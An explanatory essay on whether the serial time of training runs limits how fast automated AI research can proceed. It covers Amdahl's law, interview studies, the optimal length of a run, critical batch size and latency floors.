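# Training-run duration and small-scale experiments as limits on the speed of AI research

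## The argument that waiting for training runs limits AI research

Researchers improve AI systems mostly by experiment. They think of a change to the method, write the code for it, train and evaluate a model, and decide what to try next. A small training run may finish within hours, but a frontier run, one at the largest scale a leading developer uses, occupies a data centre for weeks or months. AI systems now do a growing share of the thinking and coding around these runs, and they work much faster than people. Researchers and forecasters disagree about how much faster this can make AI research as a whole, since the runs still have to finish.

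A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is trained in two main phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. After every batch of text, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, starting from the result of the previous adjustment. The second phase, traditionally a short one called fine-tuning, shapes how the model behaves. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that pretraining the most powerful systems takes several months of continuous computing, and that the second phase was already becoming longer and more important for ability.

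Much of that later training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or a judge scores the attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. One complete attempt is called a rollout. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, the blogger invertedpassion (2026) describes how companies prepare such tasks for sale. An expert in leveraged buyouts, for example, designs a simulated workplace with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. According to the post, the leading developers buy these environments by the thousand.

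The research cycle is the time from having an idea to getting a result that guides the next idea. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), a study for the research group Epoch AI, divided the cycle into creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. A bug or an odd result in the middle of an experiment starts a smaller cycle of guesses and tests, which must finish before the larger one can continue.

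AI systems have entered this cycle quickly. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in its *Technical primer* of November 2026, defines AI R&D automation as the growing delegation of research work to AI systems, and uses "recursive self-improvement" for full automation, with no human intervention. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, counts any use of AI that accelerates AI research, which would include a simple code-completion tool. By either definition, automation is well under way. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI R&D with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier.

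The sceptics' argument starts from here. In outline:

1. Theory alone rarely settles whether a new training method will work, so somebody has to try it.
2. A trial consists of work that goes at the researcher's speed (planning, coding, analysis) and a run that goes at the speed of the chips.
3. Automated researchers speed up the planning, coding and analysis. The run takes as long as before.
4. The choice of the next trial depends on the result of the last one, so researchers cannot start all their trials at once.
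5. However fast the researchers become, then, research cannot go faster than its chain of runs.

O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that a team working several times faster can write scripts and debug failures in hours instead of days, but still needs cluster time, power and clean data to test its ideas. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that many of a researcher's tasks, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, take a few hours, and that current AI systems can handle work of that length. However, an agent that launches an experiment in seconds still has to wait as long as a person would for it to finish.

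The fourth step is weaker than it looks, because researchers with plenty of chips don't have to wait for one result before starting the next trial. They can guess the likely results, start a follow-up for each, and discard most of them later. This saves time by using more compute, and how far researchers can take it depends on which resource is scarce.

### Three limits and two uses of a run

Total compute, the number of experiments that can run in parallel, and the serial time of one run are different limits, though writers on the subject often conflate them (O'Shei moves from experimental latency to hardware availability within a sentence). Suppose a laboratory has H chips for T days, and each experiment needs c chips for d days. The laboratory has H × T chip-days of total compute and can run H/c experiments at once. The longest chain of experiments in which each depends on the last is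 T/d, regardless of H.

With 10,000 chips, 70 days, and experiments that each take 1,000 chips for a week, the laboratory can run ten experiments at a time and a hundred in total, but no more than ten in sequence. Doubling the chips allows twenty at a time and two hundred in total, but still only ten in sequence. To fit more in sequence, the laboratory must shorten each experiment, either by making it smaller or by spreading it over more chips. The second method eventually reaches a serial floor, the shortest time a process can take no matter how many chips or workers are added.

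Economists who write about compute bottlenecks usually mean total compute. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* sets out their model, in which research progress depends on cognitive labour and compute, and neither can fully replace the other. A parameter ρ measures how easily one substitutes for the other. At ρ = −0.2, with compute fixed, an unlimited supply of automated researchers raises the pace of progress at most about thirtyfold. (In the standard formula with equal weights on the two inputs, the ceiling is 2⁵, or 32.) The model leaves out how long a run lasts, so waiting for one slow experiment could hold up a laboratory that is still far below the thirtyfold ceiling.

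Readers can seldom tell the limits apart from published figures. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, according to OpenAI's internal data, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record high in August 2026, while researchers were using the company's coding agent more and had more compute available. The increase could reflect more chips, smaller experiments or shorter ones.

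Developers use some training runs to learn whether an idea works and others to produce the improved model. A small run is often enough to test an idea. For example, a researcher can try a new rule for updating parameters on a model a thousandth of the usual size. If the result carries over to large models, this proxy experiment has replaced a frontier run at a tiny fraction of the cost and perhaps of the elapsed time. Small runs are therefore a real answer to the sceptics when the purpose is to test ideas.

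Small-scale experiments can show that a new training method works, but somebody still has to train a large model with it. This matters for recursive self-improvement because the automated researchers are copies of the last large model. They may make many discoveries about pretraining without becoming more capable until their developer retrains, that is, trains a new model from scratch with the improved methods. One retraining can incorporate many discoveries, so the long run need not lengthen every research cycle. But it determines how often the researchers improve, and estimating the size of that effect requires separate modelling. Developers can make some improvements without retraining, through brief fine-tuning, better prompts and better scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and divides up its work).

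### How waiting limits the overall speed-up

Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed for parallel computers, gives the limit on testing in numbers. Let waiting take up a share s of the research cycle, and let everything else go k times faster. A cycle that used to last one unit of time now lasts s + (1 − s)/k, so the overall speed-up is

1/(s + (1 − s)/k).

If waiting is half the cycle (s = 0.5), researchers who work 10 times faster complete cycles 1.8 times faster, and researchers who work 1,000 times faster complete them 2.0 times faster. If waiting is a tenth of the cycle (s = 0.1), the speed-ups are 5.3 and 9.9 times. The speed-up can never exceed 1/s, which is 2 in the first case and 10 in the second, so most of the disagreement is about how large s is and whether it stays constant.

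METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed Anthropic's research in November 2026. O'Shei reports that capabilities progress had doubled in a year, while staff informally estimated a twelvefold gain in their own productivity. With k = 12 and an overall speed-up of 2, the formula gives a waiting share of about 45%. This estimate is suggestive at best, because the twelvefold figure is anecdotal, METR had to redact much of its most informative evidence, and factors other than waiting could keep progress from rising as much as productivity.

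Steve Newman applied Amdahl's law to AI research in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a response to the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, whose successive milestones have research speed-ups of 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 times. An example in the discussion under Newman's post supposes that AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and that AI gives little or no help with ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1% of the total, so research cannot go more than 100 times faster. A commenter replied that the scenario assumes systems better than the best people at practically every research activity, so no slow human step remains and any remaining bottleneck would have to be compute. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman accepted part of this and conceded that he had misread some of the scenario, but he still found the highest speed-ups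 hard to believe. The exchange resolved the objection for most of the slow steps, but not for experiments.

### What AI researchers said in interviews

Two small studies interviewed people who do AI research. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked each to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, with each copy thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This would provide 900 times the cognitive labour, while compute for experiments kept growing at its usual rate. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said that a backlog of jobs was already waiting for compute. Their estimates of the overall pace of progress ranged from about 2 to 20 times today's, with great uncertainty.

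The individual answers differ most on small experiments. The last column of the table refers to the experimental part of a project.

| Researcher | Progress with full automation | Effect of using smaller experiments wherever possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years' worth in 2 years; 10 in 4 or 5; 30 in 10 | 5% faster |
| 2 | 5 years' worth in 18 months | More than from removing all bugs (1.5 to 2 times) |
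| 3 | 60 years' worth in 3 years | 10 times faster |
| 4 | 3 years' worth in about 4 months; 10 in 3 or 4 years | "massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3 years' worth in 1 year; 10 in 1 or 2 | 15% to 20% faster |

The gap between answers of 5% and tenfold is hard to explain by vagueness in the scenario, because the question was about the researchers' own daily practice. They said that small experiments were already standard and usually limited by coding time, so faster coding would allow many more. They were unsure whether the results would carry over to larger models. One gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. A laboratory that tested the method only on small models could have rejected it.

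If k is 30, overall speed-ups of 2 and 20 correspond to waiting for roughly 48% and 2% of the time. Nobody measured those shares, and the researchers' estimates allow for better experiments as well as faster work around them. Forethought found the five researchers through its interviewers' professional networks and thought them most representative of those who expect fairly quick progress.

Owen interviewed eight researchers and engineers for the Epoch study, published in August 2024. All eight stressed how much time engineering and debugging can take. Those who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task, while those who worked on large ones described scheduling and monitoring them as a serious job. This emphasis on engineering is compatible with the Forethought study, because Owen's participants were describing how they spent their working hours at the time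 and Forethought's were imagining what would remain once that work took almost no time, when waiting would make up the larger share.

Three of Owen's eight participants also raised compute as an obstacle to automation, but they worried mainly that AI agents might use a lot of it and that companies might prefer to spend it on experiments and larger models. This concern is about total compute and would apply even if every training run finished overnight. Another participant touched on the weakness of small tests, saying that frontier research includes training methods that had never worked on small models "but now work".

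Proponents of rapid acceleration reply that better researchers would change the experiments, which the sceptics treat as fixed. Forethought's report on a software intelligence explosion, meaning accelerating progress from better AI software on a fixed stock of chips, argues that automated researchers could run smaller experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. They could also predict which ideas are worth testing, remove flaws before a run and stop it once the result is clear. A commenter in the Amdahl's law discussion guessed that the best employees of AI companies already use compute ten times as well as the median employee, and that AI systems might use it a hundred times as well as the best. If such skill cut the waiting time in each cycle by a factor m, the speed-up would become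 1/(s/m + (1 − s)/k), which for s = 0.5, k = 1,000 and m = 10 is about 20 instead of 2. For the run that produces the improved model, Forethought proposes using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut training time to a third and leave a tenfold gain for a larger model. The report treats both bottlenecks as open questions.

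## How long frontier training runs last and how developers choose the length

Forethought's suggestion that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training assumes that they have some control over how long a run lasts. In recent years they have chosen longer runs. Emberson and Edelman (2025), in *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, estimated that the training time of frontier language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval: 1.3 to 1.5). They used the 38 language models that ranked among the five largest by training compute at release and for which they had an estimate of training time. Epoch AI, which published the analysis, attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs and the rest to more and faster chips.

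Few training-run durations are public. OpenAI's GPT-4 run lasted 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, according to leaked data reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Meta's Llama 3 took around 90 days. Among 95 runs up to 2023 with usable records of length and hardware, the longest was a 2019 run that lasted 4,320 hours, or six months, and no later run in the group matched it.

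### Which developers publish durations

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 questions about their flagship models, including how long the final training run took. To earn that point, a developer had to give the number of chip-hours and a duration, which could be as rough as "3 weeks". IBM, Writer and DeepSeek disclosed the duration. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists it as "Not disclosed" for o3, and CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* lists it as "We do not disclose this" for Gemini 2.5. Anthropic withheld the figure for Claude 4 as proprietary, according to CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. Mistral and Midjourney scored zero on every question about compute. The index also found that developers disclosed least about compute for the models thought to have used the most, so data are scarcest for the largest runs.

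Microsoft declined to take part in the index, but Microsoft AI's June 2026 technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, gives enough detail to calculate how long one run lasted. Microsoft pretrained the model on 30 trillion tokens with about 8,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. The run reached 90% "goodput", which is the time a run would ideally take divided by the time it actually takes. The other 10% amounted to 51 hours, so the whole run must have lasted about 510 hours, or 21 days. (Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Model Card* lists the training time as not supplied by the provider.) The 21 days exclude all reinforcement learning and a further 3.55 trillion tokens of "mid-training", which would add two or three days at the same speed.

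This was not a frontier run. The model uses about 35 billion parameters for each token, so the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token puts its training at roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An Epoch researcher cited by Transformer estimated that a run of 10²⁷ operations, about 160 times as many, would need at least 200,000 chips. The Microsoft figure shows that a developer can pretrain a competitive model in three weeks, but it is little evidence of how long the largest runs now last.

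### The optimal length of a run

Electricity and impatience are part of the reason developers don't train for longer. Another argument is that a long run can lose to a shorter one that starts later, because each run is stuck with the chips and methods available when it starts. A rival that starts six months later and finishes on the same day has less training time but better chips and methods.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a small optimisation problem. A developer with a fixed budget must finish by a date T and chooses a starting date S. The computing speed that the budget buys grows at a continuous rate g, so waiting until S gives a speed of H₀e^(gS), and the run then lasts T − S. The total computation F, and the condition for its maximum, are:

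F(S) = H₀e^(gS) × (T − S)

dF/dS = H₀e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1] = 0, so T − S = 1/g.

A short delay raises the speed of the whole run by a fraction equal to g times the delay, and shortens the running time by a fraction equal to the delay divided by the run's length. These fractions are equal when the run's length is 1/g. A developer planning a longer run than that gains by starting later.

The answer depends on what counts as improving during the wait. If something grows by a factor x each year, its continuous rate is ln x, and the rates of several improvements add up. Sevilla and colleagues worked through these cases with estimates available in 2022:

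| What improves while the developer waits | g per year | Optimal length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.281 | 3.55 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 0.822 | 1.22 years |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, budgets and algorithms | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

(The article's summary still gives "less than 3 months" for developers who cannot upgrade their chips during a run. That figure appears to predate a correction in 2023, after which the last case came to 6.5 months.)

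Growing budgets make the optimal run much shorter only if the developer has to buy all the chips at the start. A developer that can add chips during the run has no reason to delay it until more money is available, because it can spend the money when it arrives. If the calculation includes only chips and budgets, the optimal length then returns to 3.55 years. The developer can't easily switch to better algorithms during the run, because it more or less fixes the training method on the first day.

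The 2022 estimate of algorithmic progress, which came from image recognition, was that developers needed about 1.7 times less compute each year for the same result. By 2025 Epoch AI put algorithmic progress at 3 times a year and the improvement in chips at 1.35 times a year. The new g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40, which reduces the optimal length from nearly 15 months to 8.6. Nearly all of the change comes from the higher estimate for algorithms. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the optimal length is wide, at 6.1 to 14.2 months.

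The 8.6-month estimate may also be somewhat too long. Epoch left growing budgets out of the 2025 calculation because developers can add chips mid-run. But chips added late still have to run the old training method, which is a reason to start later. In May 2026 Epoch added this case to the 2022 article. Using the old growth rates, it found an optimum of 10.2 months, compared with nearly 15 when it counted only progress in chips and algorithms. With the 2025 rates for chips and algorithms and the 2022 rate of budget growth, the same formula gives about 6.6 months.

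### Faster progress makes shorter runs optimal

In this model, the best length for a run depends on how fast researchers make progress, whereas the sceptics assume it is fixed. If AI systems doubled the pace of progress, g would double and the best length would halve. The second column below uses Epoch's 2025 rates for chips and algorithms together. The third assumes a fixed stock of chips, as in a software intelligence explosion, so only algorithms improve.

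| Pace of progress | Chips and algorithms | Algorithms only |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated in 2025 | 8.6 months | 10.9 months |
| Twice as fast | 4.3 months | 5.5 months |
| Ten times as fast | 26 days | 33 days |

On the same chips, a 33-day run does a tenth of the computation of a 10.9-month run. But if algorithms improved at ten times their 2025 pace, they would make up that difference in about two and a half months, and a developer halfway through an 11-month run would be training a model that was already obsolete. Developers can't always start a new run whenever they like, and a run has a minimum length because its training steps must happen one after another. The formula leaves out both limits.

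Much of the length of today's training runs is a choice, because developers can already train for much less than the optimal time without losing much effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms). A run that lasts a fraction x of the optimal length, and ends on the same date, achieves x × e^(1−x) of the maximum effective compute. At half the optimal length, this is 82%. A 90-day run, about a third of the optimal 8.6 months, still achieves about two-thirds. A developer that wanted to retrain more often could therefore cut its runs from nine months to three, and about four months of progress at the 2025 pace would make up the loss.

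### Whether developers choose this way

The record of past runs largely suggests that developers do not plan training runs this way. If they timed their runs to get the most computation per dollar, they would use recent chips. In the 95 runs up to 2023, the average chip had been on the market for two and a half years, and developers got roughly half the computation per dollar they could have got from the best available chip. If developers were trading time against chip quality, longer runs would also tend to use worse chips than shorter ones from the same year, but they did not. Members of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, said that they and other researchers do not generally optimise for computation per dollar or think much about delaying a run to get better chips.

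Two of the model's assumptions are also doubtful. New chips appear every year or two, and most runs are shorter than that, so a developer that delays a run by a month usually gets the same chips. Chips also keep their value after the run, because the developer can go on using them or rent them out, but the model counts their whole price as a cost of a single run. If a developer could rent unlimited chips, its best plan would be to wait until the last moment and train very briefly on an enormous number of them. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that their model does not apply to a developer that rents a small part of the available capacity.

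Some of the evidence that developers could have got better value by training for longer is weaker than it looks. Among runs that lasted more than 100 hours, length accounted for about 85% of the variation in computation per dollar. But if the cost of a run is the purchase price of its chips, a run that lasts twice as long gets twice the computation for the same money, so a strong correlation is almost guaranteed when lengths differ by orders of magnitude. The pattern also held for "large" runs, but the threshold for those was 10²⁰ operations, about a 60,000th of Microsoft's 2026 run, and few of these developers were competing to build the most capable model in the world.

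The objection is right that the model doesn't describe how developers decide. Epoch's own researchers later said that in practice developers mostly weigh the improvement they see as training continues against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late. The objection is much weaker against the model as an upper limit, because developers that are in a hurry to release, or that worry about unpredictable progress or hardware failures, will stop earlier than 1/g. Of the limits cited in 2023, only the shortest, 5.4 months, conflicted with the data, because the 2019 run lasted six months. The point about chips arriving in jumps also matters less than it did in 2022. Algorithms now contribute 1.10 of the 1.40 in g, so even a developer that expects no better chips has reason to stop at about 11 months.

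Hardware failures, one of the old reasons for short runs, have also become less of a constraint. In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues cited Meta's log of training its OPT model, when failures kept the company from training for more than a day or two at a time on 128 machines. In 2026 Microsoft AI lost only 51 hours in three weeks on 8,000 chips, including 6.5 hours spent repeating work after a failure. Long runs are therefore more practical, though faster algorithmic progress makes them less worthwhile.

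### The forecast that runs will stop lengthening

Epoch AI estimated when training runs would reach the maximum useful length of 8.6 months if they kept lengthening by a factor of 1.4 a year. Its median date was May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, training compute would grow more slowly unless developers built their clusters faster or spread single runs over several clusters.

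By December 2026 the forecast had been testable for more than a year, but public evidence can hardly settle it. On Epoch's trend, a typical frontier model released that month would have trained for about seven and a half months. No published duration comes near that figure, but the developers with the largest runs don't publish theirs. Transformer describes a pause in the growth of pretraining, which it attributes to a shortage of chips and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Runs could still have grown longer during the pause, since a developer short of chips might train for longer to compensate. Reinforcement learning after pretraining now adds training time too, which makes it less clear what to count as the length of a run.

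The maximum may have moved since then. METR's finding that capabilities progress at Anthropic had doubled in a year covers only one company's models, and some of that progress will have come from additional compute. But if algorithmic progress across the industry had doubled from Epoch's 2025 estimate while chips improved as before, the optimal length would now be 4.8 months, and runs on the old trend would have passed it around the late summer of 2025. Lengthening runs further after that would have reduced developers' effective compute.

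## How far a pretraining run can be shortened

If chips and algorithms improved ten times as fast as in 2025, the best length for a run would be about a month. That only helps a developer if a frontier run can finish in a month, and buying more chips doesn't guarantee this. Each training step starts from the parameters that the last one produced, so the steps can't run at the same time. Therefore

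duration = number of steps × time per step,

and the number of steps is the total number of training tokens divided by the number in each batch.

A run on 15 trillion tokens, with 16 million in each batch, has about 940,000 steps and takes 54 days at 5 seconds per step. A developer with twice as many chips can double the batch to 32 million tokens. Each chip does as much work per step as before, so a step still takes about 5 seconds, but the run needs half as many steps and finishes in 27 days. This works only if the model learns twice as much from a batch of twice the size. If 16 million tokens is already the largest useful batch, extra chips can shorten the run only by dividing the work of each step more finely, so that each step takes less time.

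### The critical batch size

The training program uses a sample of text, called a batch, to estimate which way to change the parameters. Small batches give noisy estimates. Doubling the batch halves the variance of the estimate, which at first helps as much as taking two steps. But once the estimate is nearly exact, enlarging the batch further helps very little. In 2018 Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI called the turning point the critical batch size.

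They also found a formula for the trade-off. Let D_min be the fewest tokens that can reach a given loss, and S_min the fewest steps, which would take enormous batches. The critical batch size B_crit is D_min/S_min. With a batch of B tokens, reaching the same loss takes

tokens = D_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B).

| Batch size, relative to critical | Steps, relative to the minimum | Tokens, relative to the minimum |
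|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 11 | 1.1 |
| Half | 3 | 1.5 |
| Equal | 2 | 2 |
| Double | 1.5 | 3 |
| Ten times | 1.1 | 11 |

For a given model, compute is proportional to the number of training tokens. If the 54-day run used the critical batch size, doubling the chips and the batch size would shorten it to 41 days instead of 27 and use 50% more compute.

McCandlish and colleagues estimated the critical batch size from how much the desired parameter changes vary between examples. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), Merrill, Arora and colleagues measured it directly on OLMo, a family of open language models. They took checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from various points in training and trained each for another 2 billion tokens with different batch sizes to find the largest batch that did not noticeably raise the loss. The critical size was close to zero at the start of training,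 rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens, for models of both 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The older method's estimates were too low by several orders of magnitude. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (November 2026) uses the older method for intuition and cites the direct measurements for language models.

Since the critical batch size starts low, a developer can begin with small batches and enlarge them later. Merrill and colleagues did this with the 1-billion-parameter model, doubling the batch size twice. Their run took 43% fewer steps than the original and reached a slightly lower loss.

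#### Growth with data and model size

For *Power Lines* (2025), Bergsma, Dey and colleagues trained about 400 models with up to 3.3 billion parameters. They found that the critical batch size grows roughly as D^0.46, where D is the number of training tokens, and hardly depends on model size. Zhang and colleagues had found an exponent of 0.47 in 2024 with a rather different training method, which makes the result more credible. With ten times the data, the critical batch size is about 2.9 times as large and the minimum number of steps about 3.5 times as large, so the serial floor rises more slowly than the amount of data.

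For the 54-day run, this law gives a critical batch size of about 110 million tokens. Doubling the chips and the batch size would shorten the run to 31 days, close to the 27 days that perfect scaling would give. Training at the critical batch size would take 14 days, but would require seven times as many chips and 75% more compute than the original run. Even with an unlimited batch size, the run would still take about 7 days at 5 seconds per step. These figures extrapolate the law to more than 20 times as much data as any of the runs it is based on.

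Much of the gap between a critical size of 110 million tokens and the plateau at 17 million comes from different definitions. Bergsma and colleagues define the critical batch as one that needs twice the minimum data, while Merrill and colleagues looked for a batch that does almost no harm. By the formula, a batch that needs only 20% more data than the minimum is a fifth as large, or about 22 million tokens. There may still be a real disagreement about long runs. Merrill and colleagues found it unclear whether a critical size that levels off within a run could produce the growth that others measured between runs. If the plateau also holds in much longer runs, a batch of 16 million tokens is already near the limit, and shortening a run further with a larger batch would take a lot of extra data.

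The law has had one test on older data. BERT, a language model from 2018, was trained on about 85 billion tokens, for which the law gives a critical batch size of about 12 million tokens. Engineers who later retrained it with very large batches got no speed-up from increasing the batch size from 8 million to 17 million tokens. Bergsma and colleagues count this as agreement, but the formula predicts that the increase would have cut the number of steps by about 30%.

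*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes the critical batch size from the optimal one, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed number of tokens. Published formulas for the optimal size diverge badly at frontier scale. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, compares four of them, and for 15 trillion tokens they give anything from 7 million to 100 million tokens per batch. Schaipp's own formula predicts the loss L from the number of parameters N, the batch size M and the number of steps K:

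L = E + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ.

The other letters are constants fitted to past runs. By this formula, too, the critical size depends on the amount of data and hardly on the model. A related fit showed that the batch sizes that waste no more than 5% of compute span about a factor of four. A developer can therefore use about double the optimal batch, and half the steps, for 5% more compute. (The main formula predicts the best batch size well but the loss less well. In one fit E came out at about zero, which would mean that a large enough model could predict text perfectly.)

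The largest useful batch size also depends on the training method. Schaipp notes that Muon, a newer rule for updating parameters, allows larger batches than AdamW, which was used for most of these measurements. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that a small model trained on 10.4 billion tokens reached almost the same loss with batches of 256,000 and 2 million tokens. Under the Bergsma law, the larger batch would have needed 40% more data. The two studies' set-ups differ in several ways, so the cause of this discrepancy is uncertain, but researchers (human or automated) may well be able to raise the limit.

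### What limits the time per step

In each training step, the text has to pass through the model's layers in order, because each layer uses the previous layer's output. The program then goes through the layers in reverse to calculate the parameter changes. Developers can divide this work among chips by giving them different text from the batch (data parallelism), different layers (pipeline parallelism) or different parts of each layer's matrices (tensor parallelism). Some models activate only a few specialised sub-networks, called experts, for each token, and developers can also put different experts on different chips. Large runs combine these methods. Falcon-180B, for example, was trained on 4,096 chips, with the text split 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and the matrices 8 ways.

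Dividing the work among more chips makes each chip spend more of its time moving data. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory, so it stays busy only when it multiplies large matrices, with at least about 900 numbers on each side. Halving every side cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter. Chips also have to exchange results, once per training step with data parallelism and after every one or two matrix multiplications with tensor parallelism.

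When bandwidth, the rate at which data can move, limits a training run, adding chips still speeds it up, but by less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, estimate that doubling the chips then raises the speed by a factor of 1.6 or 1.7. Latency, the minimum delay of any operation however small, is a harder limit because more chips can't reduce it. On Nvidia's A100, they measured a floor of about 4.5 microseconds for one matrix multiplication, and sending a message between chips takes at least another microsecond or so.

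A benchmark from June 2026 shows diminishing returns from adding chips on current hardware. In MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion* (2026), the cloud company CoreWeave reports how long it took to train DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, to a set quality. The time fell from 5.54 minutes on 2,048 chips to 3.09 on 4,096 and 2.02 on 8,192. The first doubling made training 1.8 times as fast and the second only 1.5 times, though CoreWeave calls the scaling near-linear. These runs lasted only minutes, so they are weak evidence about a run of several weeks, in which fixed and recurring delays take up different shares of the time.

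### The shortest possible run

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph turned the latency limit into a minimum duration. In their simplified model each layer needs two matrix multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back. If each takes at least t seconds, a model with n layers trained on D tokens in batches of B tokens needs at least

4 × n × t × D/B seconds.

If each multiplication takes 9 microseconds, including communication, and the model has 100 layers, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. At that speed, the 940,000 steps of the example could finish in just under an hour. Latency adds almost nothing to the length of today's runs. Steps in the example take 5 seconds because of the amount of arithmetic each chip has to do.

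Their main results are for three-month runs. Beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, data movement starts to leave H100 chips idle much of the time, and beyond about 2 × 10³¹, latency makes the run impossible with any number of chips. These estimates assume 20 training tokens per parameter and chips that never fail. The closed-form formulas also use a fixed batch of 4 million tokens, whereas the full simulation lets the batch grow slowly with compute.

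In those formulas, the largest feasible run grows with the square of the time available. Turned round, the shortest feasible time grows with the square root of the compute, which gives the following durations:

| Training compute (operations) | Shortest run with efficient use of chips | Shortest run at any cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 6 days | 5 hours |
| 10²⁷ | 20 days | 15 hours |
| 10²⁸ | 64 days | 2 days |

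The limits on compute could be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 100, and a factor of 10 in compute changes the durations by a factor of about 3. Even so, a month looks feasible for a run of 10²⁷ operations. Getting enough chips is harder. Finishing the run in 20 days would take nearly 600,000 H100s at full speed, and more in practice because real runs operate well below full speed. A developer with a fixed stock of chips will usually run out of them long before the run is as short as its serial steps allow.

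The estimates depend heavily on how fast the critical batch size grows. The simulation assumes that it rises with the sixth root of compute. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* reran it with the faster growth that Zhang and colleagues had just measured, and the point where efficiency falls in a three-month run moved from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ operations. The later work by Bergsma and colleagues supports this revision, since growth as D^0.46 means growth as roughly the 0.23 power of compute when data and parameters increase together. With a still faster law from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph got 3 × 10³³, which they consider rather optimistic. Better hardware helps less. Cutting every delay to a tenth, which they think may be the most that present technology allows, moves the efficient limit only to 10²⁹ unless bandwidth improves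 as well. (Erdil and Besiroglu (2024), in *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, released a public version of the same model.)

A developer can also shorten a run by training a smaller model on more data. Small models have quicker steps, and because they need more data to reach a given loss, they can use larger batches. Bergsma and colleagues found that, when both used large batches, models with 266 million parameters trained on 80 tokens per parameter beat models with 610 million parameters trained on 20, in both time and compute. The advantage depends on how well the developer can split a single layer across chips. If it could spread a large model's matrices over more chips without adding time, only the number of steps would matter, and a large model trained on less data would finish first.

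### Shorter runs or better models

A compute multiplier is a change of method that gives the same capability for less training compute. It lets a developer finish training sooner or train a better model. The table below assumes a tenfold gain and the same chips as the 54-day run. The last column uses a refitted version of the Chinchilla scaling law and refers to the part of the loss that more parameters and data can remove.

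| Use of a tenfold gain | Length of the run | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| All on time | 5.4 days | Unchanged |
| Split evenly | 17 days | 19% lower |
| All on the model | 54 days | 34% lower |

Developers have mostly chosen better models, since their runs grew longer even while algorithms improved.

On a fixed stock of chips, a tenfold saving in compute shortens a run tenfold as long as the run stays well above its serial floor, the minimum time its sequential steps take. Near that floor, the same saving shortens the run by less. If a new method needs a tenth of the data, the minimum number of steps falls only 3.5-fold because the critical batch size also shrinks. If it needs the same data but a tenth of the arithmetic per token, the number of steps doesn't fall, so the run gets shorter only if each step is faster. A laboratory with many chips would therefore find it harder to shorten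 its runs with better algorithms than a laboratory with few.

### Starting from an existing model

A developer can avoid much of a new run by reusing the previous model. The simplest way is continued pretraining, which means training the old model further on new data. Microsoft AI's mid-training is one example. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) compared this with training from scratch on the old and new data together. They raised the learning rate again, lowered it gradually, and mixed in some of the old data so that the model would not forget it. This matched full retraining for models of 405 million and 10 billion parameters, using a fraction of the compute. However, they added only new data, and a discovery about architecture is harder to add this way because the old parameters fit the old design.

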